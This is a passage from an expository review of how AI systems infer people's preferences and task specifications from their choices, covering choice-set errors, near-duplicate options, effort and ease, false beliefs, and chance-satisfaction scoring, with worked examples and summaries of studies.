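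The theorem is of little practical help to a designer. It holds only if mistakes in both directions are equally common, but a designer who lists everything in the shop will mostly err by including things the shopper missed. It also does not apply when the shopper missed the best option, since they would have chosen differently from the larger set.

A fifth gridworld shows that a small error of that kind can do damage. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached that square. When the person demonstrated a long route through some lava, the robot inferred that they had rejected the lava-free one, and its regret was 0.666.

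In B3, regret reached 24.7 in the worst trial. In one example, a person has only two routes available, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes a set of options in which every other route is shorter and crosses less lava, so it concludes that the person wants a long route with plenty of lava, the opposite of what the person wants.

The desk example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shelf matters more, but the person hasn't noticed that it is broken and clears the desk instead of doing nothing. A system that assumes the person was choosing between the desk and the shelf will assign a probability of 0.88 to "desk matters more", even though the person chose the worse of those two options under the true specification.

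### Assuming that the person could have done less

Since the system will often get the choice set wrong, the designer can try to control the direction of the error. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, propose deliberately underestimating what the person could have done. In their example, someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee and can't help spilling some. If the assumed choice set includes holding the cup level, the robot will infer that the person wanted to spill the coffee.

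The argument for underestimating the set of options is simplest for a person who always picks their best option. If the system assumes only options the person really had, including the chosen one, the choice is still the best of them under the true specification, so the update can't rule that specification out. In the worst case, the assumed set contains only the choice, and the system learns nothing. If the system assumes options the person lacked, one of them may be better than the choice under the true specification. The update then gives the true specification a probability of zero, and the system can become certain of a false one.

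People trying to show the right behavior rarely show the wrong one, so the system can't rely on demonstrations to reveal what else they could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a person who can either tilt the coffee cup or flip it over completely. With β = 5, the chance of seeing at least one flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their method therefore generates alternatives by working out what would have happened in each demonstration with small random errors, with fewer joystick commands, or with commands that changed less often. Most of these versions spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

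Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with ten students, who each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks. Their method estimated what the students wanted more accurately than a standard method that assumes people can demonstrate anything. It also had lower regret, and the students rated it higher. But the researchers had designed all three tasks so that nobody could demonstrate them properly, for example by adding random noise to the arm's movements. The study therefore could not measure how much is lost by using the method with a capable person.

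Leaving out an option the person considered can lose a lot of information. If the person in the running example had seen the broken shelf and still cleared the desk, a system that assumed the desk was the only option would keep its probability at 0.50, when the evidence justified 0.88. The probability would stay at 0.50 no matter how many times the person made the same choice.

Freedman and colleagues give the opposite advice. They suggest assuming a large choice set, because it makes the disastrous partial overlap of B3 less likely. Their own results support this mainly for people who had access to the best option, for whom a set that was too large slightly helped. For people who lacked it, a set that was too large still did harm. In the desk example, adding "do nothing" to the system's assumed set of desk and shelf leaves the odds at 7.4 and the false belief at 0.88. Underestimating therefore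 looks safer when the person is likely to have limits that the system can't see, and a large set looks better when the person is skilled and well informed. (Options that are available but hard raise a separate problem, which needs its own adjustment.)

A third approach is to treat the choice set as uncertain and infer it along with the specification. Suppose the system assigns a 50% chance that the person noticed the shelf. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability that the person clears the desk is about 0.92 if the desk matters more and 0.50 if the shelf does. After the person clears the desk, the probability that the desk matters more rises to 0.65, between the 0.53 for a person who missed the shelf and the 0.88 for one who saw it.

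Observing more of a person's choices can help separate the two explanations. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) recovers choice sets and preferences together from repeated purchases, provided there are few possible choice sets or the record is long enough. Using data on breakfast cereal, the paper finds that ignoring the hidden choice sets can bias the estimated preferences.

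Barseghyan and colleagues make a much weaker assumption, that everyone considered at least some minimum number of options. If a person had three jobs to do and considered at least two of them, choosing to clear the desk shows only that clearing it isn't the job they value least. Assumptions this weak generally narrow preferences to a range rather than a single answer.

### Near-copies of the same option

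Even a complete list of options can distort the inference if some of them are nearly the same. Jern and colleagues repeat a classic example from economics in which a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, so the softmax rule gives each a probability of 1/2. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter should be as likely to drive as before, but the rule lowers the probability of driving to 1/3.

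The same flaw affects what a system learns, because describing one job in more detail changes the strength of the evidence. Suppose the designer lists three ways of mending the shelf, with screws, nails or glue, and values them all equally. If the person clears the desk, the belief that the desk matters more rises to 0.94 instead of 0.88, because someone who cared more about the shelf would have rejected three good options. If the person mends the shelf with glue, the belief that the shelf matters more reaches only 0.77, because screws and nails would have been just as good.

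This may also explain why overly small choice sets made the robot overconfident in Freedman and colleagues' gridworlds. Leaving out options that resemble the chosen one makes the choice look like stronger evidence, just as removing screws and nails from the list would raise 0.77 back to 0.88. Jonnavittula and Losey's guarantee of caution assumes the person never errs, so it doesn't cover this effect.

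Near-copies are unavoidable in robotics, because there are infinitely many slightly different paths around any obstacle. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for them by dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options in the set, itself included:

P(option | s) ∝ exp(β × value under s) ÷ [the sum of the option's similarity to every option in the choice set]

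If the three ways of mending the shelf count as identical to one another and completely unlike clearing the desk, the method divides each of their weights by 3. Together they then count as one option, and the beliefs return to 0.88. For movements, the similarity of two paths falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. The method sets the width of the curve automatically from the spread of features among sampled paths.

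Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 people recruited online. One group saw two equally short paths around an obstacle, one on each side, and 47.5% chose the left path. Another group saw two additional paths on the right. The softmax rule predicted that the share choosing left would fall to 23%, while the corrected rule, LESS, predicted no change. The actual share was 41%. This differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though the second group had only 37 people.

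Whether the correction improves inference depends on how people choose. In simulations, LESS recovered preferences better when the simulated people followed LESS, and the ordinary rule did better when they followed softmax. In a test with a robot arm, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a mug, and the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of other paths. On the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the ordinary rule across samples of up to 100 paths, and about the same results with 300 or more. When the robot pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the ordinary rule. The correction also depends on the designer choosing features that reflect which paths people consider similar.

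Near-copies cause a related problem when developers train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Each person sees both options, so the choice set is known, but the dataset may contain many versions of one answer. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, so extra copies of an answer favor the answers that tend to beat it.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-copies of an answer can significantly change the rewards that the standard method learns. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closest to it, so near-copies share a weight. They tested it on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's top-rated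 topic from romance to art, while the weighted method's ratings barely changed. They built this dataset to show the problem, and they leave open how often near-copies distort the rewards learned from real datasets.

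## Adjusting for how easy each option is to achieve

An option can be available to a person and still be hard to achieve. Almost anyone can clear a desk, but mending a shelf takes tools and some skill, and the repair may not hold. Many people would start with the desk even if they cared more about the shelf. A system that ignores ease will treat that choice as evidence that they care more about the desk. Because people often choose what is easy, the system will consistently overestimate how much they value easy options.

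The person chooses between attempts, which can fail or take more effort than the result is worth, but the running example has so far given each option the value of a finished job. *Ease* means how achievable an option is for the person, measured by the chance of success or by the time and effort required. A designer can account for ease by multiplying an option's value by its chance of success, subtracting a penalty for time and effort, or giving a lower prior to goals that take more time and effort to reach.

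### Multiplying, subtracting and changing the prior

Multiplication gives the expected value of an attempt, if a failed attempt is worth 0:

P(option | s) ∝ exp(β × chance of success × value under s)

Suppose the person has a 0.9 chance of clearing the desk and a 0.3 chance of mending the shelf. As before, β is 4, the preferred job is worth 1, and the other is worth 0.5.

If the desk matters more, trying to clear it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and trying to mend the shelf is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The person picks the desk with probability 0.95. If the shelf matters more, trying to clear the desk is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and trying to mend the shelf is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The desk still has the higher expected value, and the person picks it with probability 0.65.

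The person is now likely to choose the desk under both candidates, so seeing them choose it raises the belief in "desk matters more" only from 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.88 when ease was ignored. If the person tries to mend the shelf instead, that choice has probability 0.05 under "desk matters more" and 0.35 under "shelf matters more", so the belief in "shelf matters more" rises to 0.88.

Subtraction suits time and effort better, because the person spends them whether or not the job succeeds:

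P(option | s) ∝ exp(β × (value under s − cost))

Effort has to be measured in the same units as value. If the desk takes 0.1 units of effort and the shelf takes 0.5, choosing the desk raises the belief in "desk matters more" to 0.71, and choosing the shelf raises the belief in "shelf matters more" to 0.96. The adjusted value of a job that is both risky and tiring is its value times its chance of success, minus the effort it takes.

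*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) gives goals that are easier to reach a higher prior probability. NIPE takes a written description of a game-show obstacle course and infers which trophy a contestant is trying to reach. It sets the prior probability of each goal g in proportion to 1 ÷ C(g), where C(g) is the cost of the shortest plan that reaches g from the starting position.

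In one scenario, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of the contestant, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. The formula gives them priors of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19. After the contestant walks 4 steps south, past the silver, NIPE strongly favours the bronze despite its low prior. Ease also affects NIPE's likelihood, since a step is more probable if it lies on an easy route to the goal. The prior covers which goal the contestant picked and the likelihood covers how they reach it, so ease isn't counted twice.

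Ying and colleagues recruited 46 people to rate 18 scenarios and left out six who usually disagreed with the majority. NIPE's answers correlated at 0.93 with the average ratings of the other 40. That supports the model as a whole but is weak evidence about this particular prior. The formula is also odd in that doubling every distance leaves the priors unchanged, and it fails when the contestant has already reached a goal, because the distance is then zero.

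A prior like this suits inferring what someone is trying to do now, but it can badly mislead a system used to infer what they care about. Suppose the desk takes one hour and the shelf three. If the system used 1 ÷ C as its prior on the two candidates, it would start with a belief of 0.75 in "desk matters more", and a desk choice would raise that to 0.96. The easy choice would leave the system more confident than if it had ignored ease.

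| Treatment of ease | Belief in "desk matters more" after a desk choice | Belief in "shelf matters more" after a shelf choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Value × chance of success | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Value − cost | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Cost-based prior on what matters | 0.96 | 0.71 |

### Why the harder choice is usually stronger evidence

With multiplication, a shelf choice changes the odds by a factor of 7.5 and a desk choice by a factor of only 1.5, so it takes about five desk choices to cancel one shelf choice. Someone might clear the desk just because it is easier, but a person who takes on the harder job probably has a reason to want it done.

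The shelf choice gives 0.88 both with multiplication and with no adjustment because two effects happen to cancel. Adjusting for ease makes the shelf choice more surprising, and therefore stronger evidence. But multiplying by 0.9 and 0.3 also shrinks the differences in value between the candidates, which makes every choice weaker evidence. Subtraction doesn't change those differences, so the shelf choice is stronger evidence and gives 0.96.

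The rule also applies when a person is offered one thing and can take it or leave it. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes four cases. Someone who goes to great trouble for a thing must value it highly, while someone who accepts it when getting it requires almost no effort may value it a lot or a little. Turning down something easy to get shows that the person hardly wants it, but turning down something difficult shows very little about how much they want it.

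A choice is more informative when it was less likely on average across the candidates, and difficulty is only one reason a choice may be unlikely. Suppose a flatmate promises to cook dinner if the person mends the shelf, and the dinner is worth 2 whichever job matters more. With the same chances of success as before, most people will now try the shelf. Choosing the shelf raises the belief in "shelf matters more" to only 0.71, while choosing the desk raises the belief in "desk matters more" to 0.82. The desk is the easier job, but choosing it is now stronger evidence because the person gave up a chance of dinner to do so.

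The rule also reverses when the person enjoys the effort. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that an action can be rewarding in itself. If the person likes carpentry, so that mending the shelf has a cost of −0.3 instead of 0.5, the figures in the subtraction row swap to 0.96 after a desk choice and 0.71 after a shelf choice.

If the two jobs are equally easy, neither choice is stronger than the other. And if the shelf is so hard that nearly everyone clears the desk whatever they care about, a desk choice carries almost no information. (An option that the person could not take at all doesn't belong in the choice set.)

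### Evidence that people allow for ease

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people understand each other through a *naive utility calculus*. People assume that others choose whatever gives the largest reward minus cost, and work backwards from what others do to what they want. The formal version combines Bayes' rule with the softmax rule applied to reward minus cost. The calculus describes how people explain behaviour rather than how they behave, and the researchers note that utility theory often predicts real economic decisions badly.

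*I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014) tested parts of the idea on five- and six-year-olds. In the study, a puppet called Ernie chose between a banana and a slice of watermelon. When both were on a short box, Ernie took the banana. When the banana was on a tall box that tired him out, he took the watermelon. He had chosen each fruit once, so a child who only counted choices would conclude that he liked them equally. Of the 16 children, 12 said he preferred the banana. In a control version, the fruit lay on the table beside the boxes, equally easy to reach, and 7 of 16 children gave the matching answer, about as many as guessing would produce.

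A second experiment tested whether children could infer ability instead of preference. Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, and Grover liked them equally. Both took the cracker from the short box and left the cookie on the tall one. The experimenter asked which puppet couldn't climb. Twelve of 16 children named Cookie Monster, who had passed up the snack he preferred. In a version that reversed the puppets' roles, 13 of 16 answered correctly. The puppets had behaved identically, so the children must have used what they knew about each one's preferences.

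These children were told either how difficult the boxes were or what the puppets liked, and had to work out only the other. The experiments don't show that children can infer cost and reward together, or judge how much someone prefers one thing to another.

Even infants seem to connect effort with value. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants animations of a character that jumped a low barrier, but refused a medium barrier, to reach one target. To reach another target, it jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one. It therefore approached and refused each target equally often. Both targets then appeared on level ground, at the same distance, and the character went to one of them.

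Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so if these infants had inferred which target the character valued more, they should have looked longer when it chose the other one. On average, they looked for 27.0 seconds when the character chose the target it had worked less hard for, and for 21.6 seconds when it chose the one it had worked harder for.

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment with barriers, then with ramps of different steepness, and then with gaps of different widths, so it is unlikely that the infants were responding only to the height of a jump or the length of a path. The effect in each experiment was moderate, at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and looking time is an indirect measure. But all three effects were in the same direction, and the combined result is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Liu and colleagues tested only physical effort, so it remains unclear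 whether infants make the same inference about risk or mental effort.

Adults also treat social awkwardness as making an option harder to choose. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants. People read short stories about two characters, such as a pair who might share a burrito from a food truck. The pair could walk away, fetch a knife to divide the burrito, or take bites from the same end. Fetching the knife takes effort, while sharing bites takes none but feels uncomfortable for people who aren't close.

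Their model adds the two costs together:

cost = physical effort + risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how exposed an action leaves the two people to each other, and intimacy runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for a close one. The parameter γ sets how quickly closeness removes the discomfort. A language model lists other actions the pair could have taken and scores each action for effort, risk and how well it satisfies the pair's wishes.

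The participants' judgments followed the rule about hard choices. They took sharing food as stronger evidence of wanting it when the pair were coworkers than when they were a couple, and declining to share as stronger evidence of not wanting it when the pair were a couple. Participants also inferred the relationship from the choice. They treated two people biting the same burrito as a sign of a close relationship, but a weaker one if the pair were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away.

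The model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.987 to 0.991. A version without discomfort reproduced the effects of physical effort, but its predictions hardly changed with the relationship. A version with only discomfort couldn't explain why hunger or a missing knife changed the conclusion. With weights fitted only to the food stories, the full model's predictions still correlated at 0.977 with judgments about other situations, such as sharing a sleeping bag or discussing salaries.

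The stories about food were set in the United States, and what counts as awkward varies between cultures. But the result matters for a household system. A guest may leave a host's cluttered desk alone because touching someone else's papers feels rude. A system that considers only time and physical effort would infer that the guest doesn't mind the mess.

### Ease as the person sees it

People act on the difficulty they expect, which may differ from the real difficulty. Suppose the broken shelf only needs a clip pushed back into place, so the true chance of mending it is 0.9, but the person thinks the job needs a drill and puts their chance of success at 0.1. The shelf matters more to them, but they still pick the desk 80% of the time.

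If a system's model includes the clip and assumes the person knows about it, the system will use 0.9 for both jobs. It then predicts a desk choice 86% of the time if the desk matters more and 14% if the shelf does. One desk choice raises the probability it assigns to "desk matters more" to 0.86, when the person's own view of the jobs would justify only 0.55. More observations push that probability towards 1, even though the candidate is wrong, because the person's actual rate of 80% is much closer to 86% than to 14%.

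Young children can recognize that someone's choice may rest on a mistaken expectation. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck". Four-year-olds could tell that this puppet was the one who had never seen the fruits before. Its choice reflected what it expected to like, so the choice was weaker evidence of its lasting preferences.

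The same problem arises when people judge what a robot does. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood, so it sensibly cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know that it gets stuck gives it a low rating, and a system that assumes the owner does know will draw the wrong conclusion from that rating.

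The GeReL method uses people's ratings to jointly infer the reward and what the person believes the robot's actions will do. In a simulation on a 7 × 7 grid, the person had "up" and "down" reversed. GeReL's estimate of the reward ended at a distance of 12.2 from the true one. The estimate from a version that assumed the person's beliefs were correct moved in the opposite direction from the true reward and ended at a distance of 26.7.

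Gong and Zhang also showed people a robot fetching coffee in the rain. The robot could use an umbrella, but holding one might make it spill the coffee. Half the participants saw a humanoid robot and half saw a wheeled one. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but participants expected it to spill more, rating the risk at 3.6 out of 5 against 2.9 for the wheeled robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet, at 3.7 against 2.8. GeReL recovered both differences from the ratings of the robots' behaviour. The version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct estimated that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet.

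This is a useful but small demonstration that a false belief can reverse an inferred preference. Only 12 valid responses remained for each robot, and the study tested whether the method reproduced a difference between two groups' average answers.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study a related case in which a person compares two short clips of a robot. The person wants the robot to reach some treasure quickly. In one clip, the robot moves to the left edge of a grid, and in the other it moves towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer the first clip. If the system knows this belief is false and assumes the person knows it too, it may infer that the person places a large reward at the left edge.

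Marklund and Van Roy score each clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = rewards earned during the clip + the person's estimate of the rewards still to come

The system fits both terms to the person's choices. The false belief about the grid affects the estimate of what is to come, not the reward for reaching the treasure. This provably works under two assumptions. Some reward function must represent the person's preferences over complete futures. The person must also judge every clip by imagining the same way for events to continue, and the clip's ending must have no lasting influence on those events.

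The test used two simulated people on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than a person would answer about a grid of 25 squares. Comparing clips that end in the same place speeds learning, because the estimates of what comes next are equal and cancel out. For a household robot, that might mean showing the person two ways of clearing the desk that leave the room in the same state.

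Working out how to reach a goal can be hard. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) note that earlier methods for recognising plans gave longer plans exponentially lower probabilities and assumed that people could always reach their goals. Those methods cannot explain well why a player who wants a gem behind locked doors would use their only key on the nearest door and get stuck, when they should have collected two more keys first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model a person who looks a limited distance ahead, acts on a partial plan and then plans again. A system using this model can still infer that the player wanted the gem, even though the player has made it impossible to reach.

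### Separating cost from value

So far, the system has been given how hard each option is, or at least how hard the person believed it was. If the system has to infer difficulty too, a single kind of choice isn't enough to separate it from preference. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues give the example of Sally, who climbs over a wall to get a cookie. She may love cookies, or she may find the wall easy to climb.

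In the desk example, suppose clearing the desk is worth 1, minus 0.2 for effort. Mending the shelf may be worth 0.5, minus 0.2 for effort, or 1.5, minus 1.2 for effort. Its net value is 0.3 either way, so both explanations predict that the person will clear the desk with probability 0.88. Even a thousand observations of this choice would not change the odds between them. Multiplying value by the chance of success has the same problem, since a value of 1 with a 0.3 chance gives the same result as a value of 0.5 with a 0.6 chance.

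The difference matters a great deal to a system that offers help, because if the system does the work, the person is spared the effort and only the value of the result counts. The system should clear the desk if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it should mend the shelf, which the person wants more but has been avoiding.

We can tell the explanations apart by seeing the same options at a different difficulty. For example, a neighbour might drop off a bracket that halves the effort of mending the shelf, or do enough of the work to make it as easy as the desk.

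| Explanation | P(desk) now | P(desk) with the shelf's effort halved | P(desk) with the shelf as easy as the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf worth 0.5, costs 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Shelf worth 1.5, costs 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

If the person mends the shelf once the job takes half the effort, a system that started with even odds should assign a probability of 0.78 to the explanation in which the shelf is worth 1.5. If the jobs are equally easy and the person still clears the desk, it should assign 0.88 to the other explanation. Similarly, when both pieces of fruit were on the short box, Ernie's choice revealed which he liked.

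Not every change in difficulty helps distinguish the explanations. The new bracket does because the effort it saves is 0.1 under one explanation and 0.6 under the other. If it saved exactly 0.1 under both, both would still predict the desk with a probability of 0.83. The comparison also assumes that the person's values stay the same and that they notice the change, since someone who hasn't seen the new bracket will go on avoiding the shelf.

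When the person's beliefs must also be inferred, more explanations can fit the same choices. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of reward and belief can fit the same ratings, and that their method relies partly on its prior to choose between them. A person who avoids the shelf may not care about it, may find the work tiring, or may wrongly expect to fail. Making the job easier would not distinguish the last two explanations unless the person's expectations were also known.

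Children can pick out an informative test when only one quantity is unknown. In another of the 2014 experiments, they had to find out whether Cookie Monster could climb the tall box by choosing where to put a cookie and a cracker. His choice would depend on how hard the climb was for him only if the cookie was on the tall box, because he would take it from the short box whether or not he could climb. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that 14 of 16 children put the cookie, which he preferred, on the tall box.

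## Scoring a specification by how often chance would satisfy it

When the candidates are rules that a course of events either satisfies or violates, it also matters how easily each rule could be satisfied by chance. A person who spends an hour at their desk satisfies the rule "the ceiling never falls down", but almost anyone doing almost anything would satisfy it too, so the hour is no evidence that they care about the ceiling. If they leave the desk bare and every paper in its folder, that is good evidence that they wanted the desk clear, because aimless rummaging would almost never leave it that way.

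The *chance satisfaction rate* of a specification is the probability that random actions would satisfy it. This is different from how hard an option is for a particular person, which depends on the effort it takes and their chance of success. Most people can easily clear a desk, but moving things around at random would hardly ever clear it.

### Deriving the score

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a likelihood. Like Jeon and colleagues' derivation of the softmax rule, theirs picks the distribution with maximum entropy. The one assumption is that a person with specification s satisfies it with some probability p. The resulting distribution is

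P(demonstration | s) = w × exp(λ × v) ÷ Z

Here w is the probability that the person's actions would have the outcomes they did, and v is 1 if the demonstration satisfies s and 0 if it violates it. λ is set so that the overall success rate equals p, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is close to the softmax rule, with λ in place of β and v limited to two values.

Because v can only be 0 or 1, λ and Z drop out. Compared with random behaviour, the formula multiplies the probability of every satisfying demonstration by one factor and the probability of every violating demonstration by another. Call the chance satisfaction rate q. Random actions satisfy s with probability q and the person satisfies it with probability p, so the factors have to be

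p ÷ q for a demonstration that satisfies s

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q) for a demonstration that violates s

The probability of the demonstration under random actions is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. If k out of N independent demonstrations satisfy s, its likelihood relative to random behaviour is

(p ÷ q)^k × ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))^(N − k)

The system doesn't know p, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate it as k ÷ N, the share of demonstrations that satisfy s. Taking the logarithm then gives the score:

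score = N × [p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))]

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed satisfaction rate and the chance rate. It is 0 when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The same measure determines which false candidate a misspecified system settles on.

The divergence is also large when a person satisfies a rule much less often than chance would, so "keep the desk clear" and "don't keep the desk clear" would get the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the person does at least as well as random actions would, and give a specification zero probability if p is below q. They give all other candidates equal priors.

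A rule that every course of events satisfies scores 0, the same as random behaviour. This removes the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found with all-zero rewards.

### Five demonstrations

Suppose a system records five evenings in the room with the half-finished jigsaw. Specification A is "the jigsaw is never broken", and random actions would satisfy it half the time. Specification B is "the jigsaw is never broken and the desk ends up clear", which random actions would satisfy one time in ten.

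If the person satisfies both A and B on all five evenings, p is 1 for each. A's likelihood relative to random behaviour is (1 ÷ 0.5)^5 = 32, and B's is (1 ÷ 0.1)^5 = 100,000. With equal priors, the odds favour B by 3,125 to 1.

Suppose the person leaves the desk half-cleared on one of the evenings, which violates B but not A. The estimate of p for B falls to 0.8, and its likelihood falls to 8^4 × (0.2 ÷ 0.9) = 910. The odds still favour B by about 28 to 1.

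| Demonstrations that satisfy B (all five satisfy A) | Likelihood of B relative to random | Odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,125 to 1 |
| 4 | 910 | 28 to 1 |
| 3 | 43 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 1 to 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 to 26 |
| 0 | 0 | B ruled out |

B still scores slightly higher when the person violates it on two evenings out of five. The method takes the violations to mean that the person is only 60% reliable, which is still six times the chance rate.

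Whether this tolerance is good depends on why the person violated the rule. If the phone rang while they were clearing the desk, the method should overlook the violation. But if they left the papers out on purpose because they needed them the next morning, the rule they care about has an exception that B lacks, and the method treats that exception as a slip. It can't distinguish the two cases because it only records that the demonstration violated B.

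The figure of 28 to 1 also relies on the strong assumption that people act at random when they don't care about the result. Under A, the person cares only about protecting the jigsaw, so they would clear the desk on only a fifth of evenings. The chance of their doing so on exactly four evenings out of five is 0.6%. But someone who always tidies up before bed out of habit, without caring much about the result, would clear the desk just as often as someone who wants it clear.

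The cut-off at chance can also be too harsh. If the person loves the jigsaw but clumsily breaks it on three evenings out of five, p for A is 0.4. That is below the chance rate of 0.5, so A gets zero probability even though it is correct. Later demonstrations can restore A, since the system recalculates p each time.

### Searching the candidates in order

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a rule is quick, but calculating the rule's chance rate is slow. In general this calculation is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. The search should therefore calculate as few chance rates as possible.

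The system can skip most specifications because some contain others. Every course of events that satisfies B also satisfies A, so B's chance rate can't be higher than A's. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, p is the same, and B scores at least as well as A. The system can then skip A without knowing its chance rate.

When the candidate rules form a single chain, each containing the one before, five demonstrations divide the chain into at most six groups, by how many demonstrations satisfy each rule. Only the narrowest rule in each group can score best, and a binary search finds it. Most candidate sets branch, so the general search starts from a rule that nothing satisfies and works outwards to broader ones. It calculates a rule's chance rate only if that rule accepts more demonstrations than every rule directly inside it.

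Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot started with the rules that it had to reach a yellow tile to recharge and must never touch red tiles, which were lava. It had to infer that after stepping in blue water it must dry off on a brown tile before recharging. The researchers supplied five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules built from a small grammar.

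The search found exactly the missing rule in about 95 seconds. It calculated 172 chance rates, 18% of the number needed to check every candidate. The robot could then join the new rule to the old one with "and", and any plan that satisfied the combined rule would obey both. Reward functions are harder to combine and transfer safely. In a simpler version of the grid, a reward learned from demonstrations kept the robot out of the lava, but the same reward led it into the lava after one recharging tile was removed.

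The result is a proof of concept, because the grammar contained the right rule and the demonstrations came from an imagined operator trying to convey it.

### When success depends on luck

The 2017 formula allows impossible success rates when actions can have more than one outcome. Suppose a person can either glue the shelf or leave it alone, and the glue holds half the time. Nobody can mend the shelf more than 50% of the time, yet the formula allows a success rate of 90%. This is because it raises the probability of the whole successful course of events, including the glue holding, which the person can't control.

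Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, correct this by letting the specification influence only the person's actions. Their method works backwards from the end of each possible sequence of events. A sequence has value θ if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. Before a chance event, the method averages the values of the possible outcomes. Before a choice, it applies the softmax rule to the available actions. It then adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the observed one.

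In the shelf example, suppose someone who wants the shelf mended picks the glue 90% of the time and succeeds 45% of the time. Random actions pick the glue half the time and succeed 25% of the time. If the person uses the glue and it fails, the 2017 formula multiplies the likelihood of "mend the shelf" by 0.55 ÷ 0.75 = 0.73, so the failed attempt counts against that specification. The causal version multiplies it by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, because choosing the glue is evidence of wanting the shelf mended even if the glue fails.

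The number of possible histories multiplies at every step, so the calculation could take exponentially longer as demonstrations lengthen. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid this by merging histories that lead to equivalent situations, which gives a diagram that grows only in proportion to the length of the demonstrations.

A test of the method used another tile grid, where the agent slipped to the left with probability 1/32 at each step. In one of the six demonstrations, the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The failed demonstration was not labelled. The table gives each rule's log-likelihood relative to random behaviour.

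| Specification | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Recharge, avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet (the true task) | 27 |
| Recharge, and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |

The true task scores 12 higher than its closest rival, which corresponds to odds of about 160,000 to 1. The negative scores are also new, since the original score can't fall below that of random behaviour unless the person does worse than chance. "Avoid lava" probably scores badly because someone with only that aim would have stayed well away from the lava, while the demonstrations went past it to reach the recharging tile. Behaviour that satisfies a rule can therefore count against it if someone with only that aim would be unlikely to behave that way.

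In a second test, the system had a single failed demonstration, in which the wind blew an agent off course on its way to the yellow tile. The causal version made the true task more than three times as likely as the alternatives. The 2017 formula ranked the true task last, below both of its parts and random behaviour.

### Counting clauses instead of calculating chance

To calculate what chance would achieve, both methods need a model of what actions do. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses an approximation that doesn't need one. Each candidate specification combines three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, jobs that must eventually get done, and pairs of jobs that must be done in a certain order.

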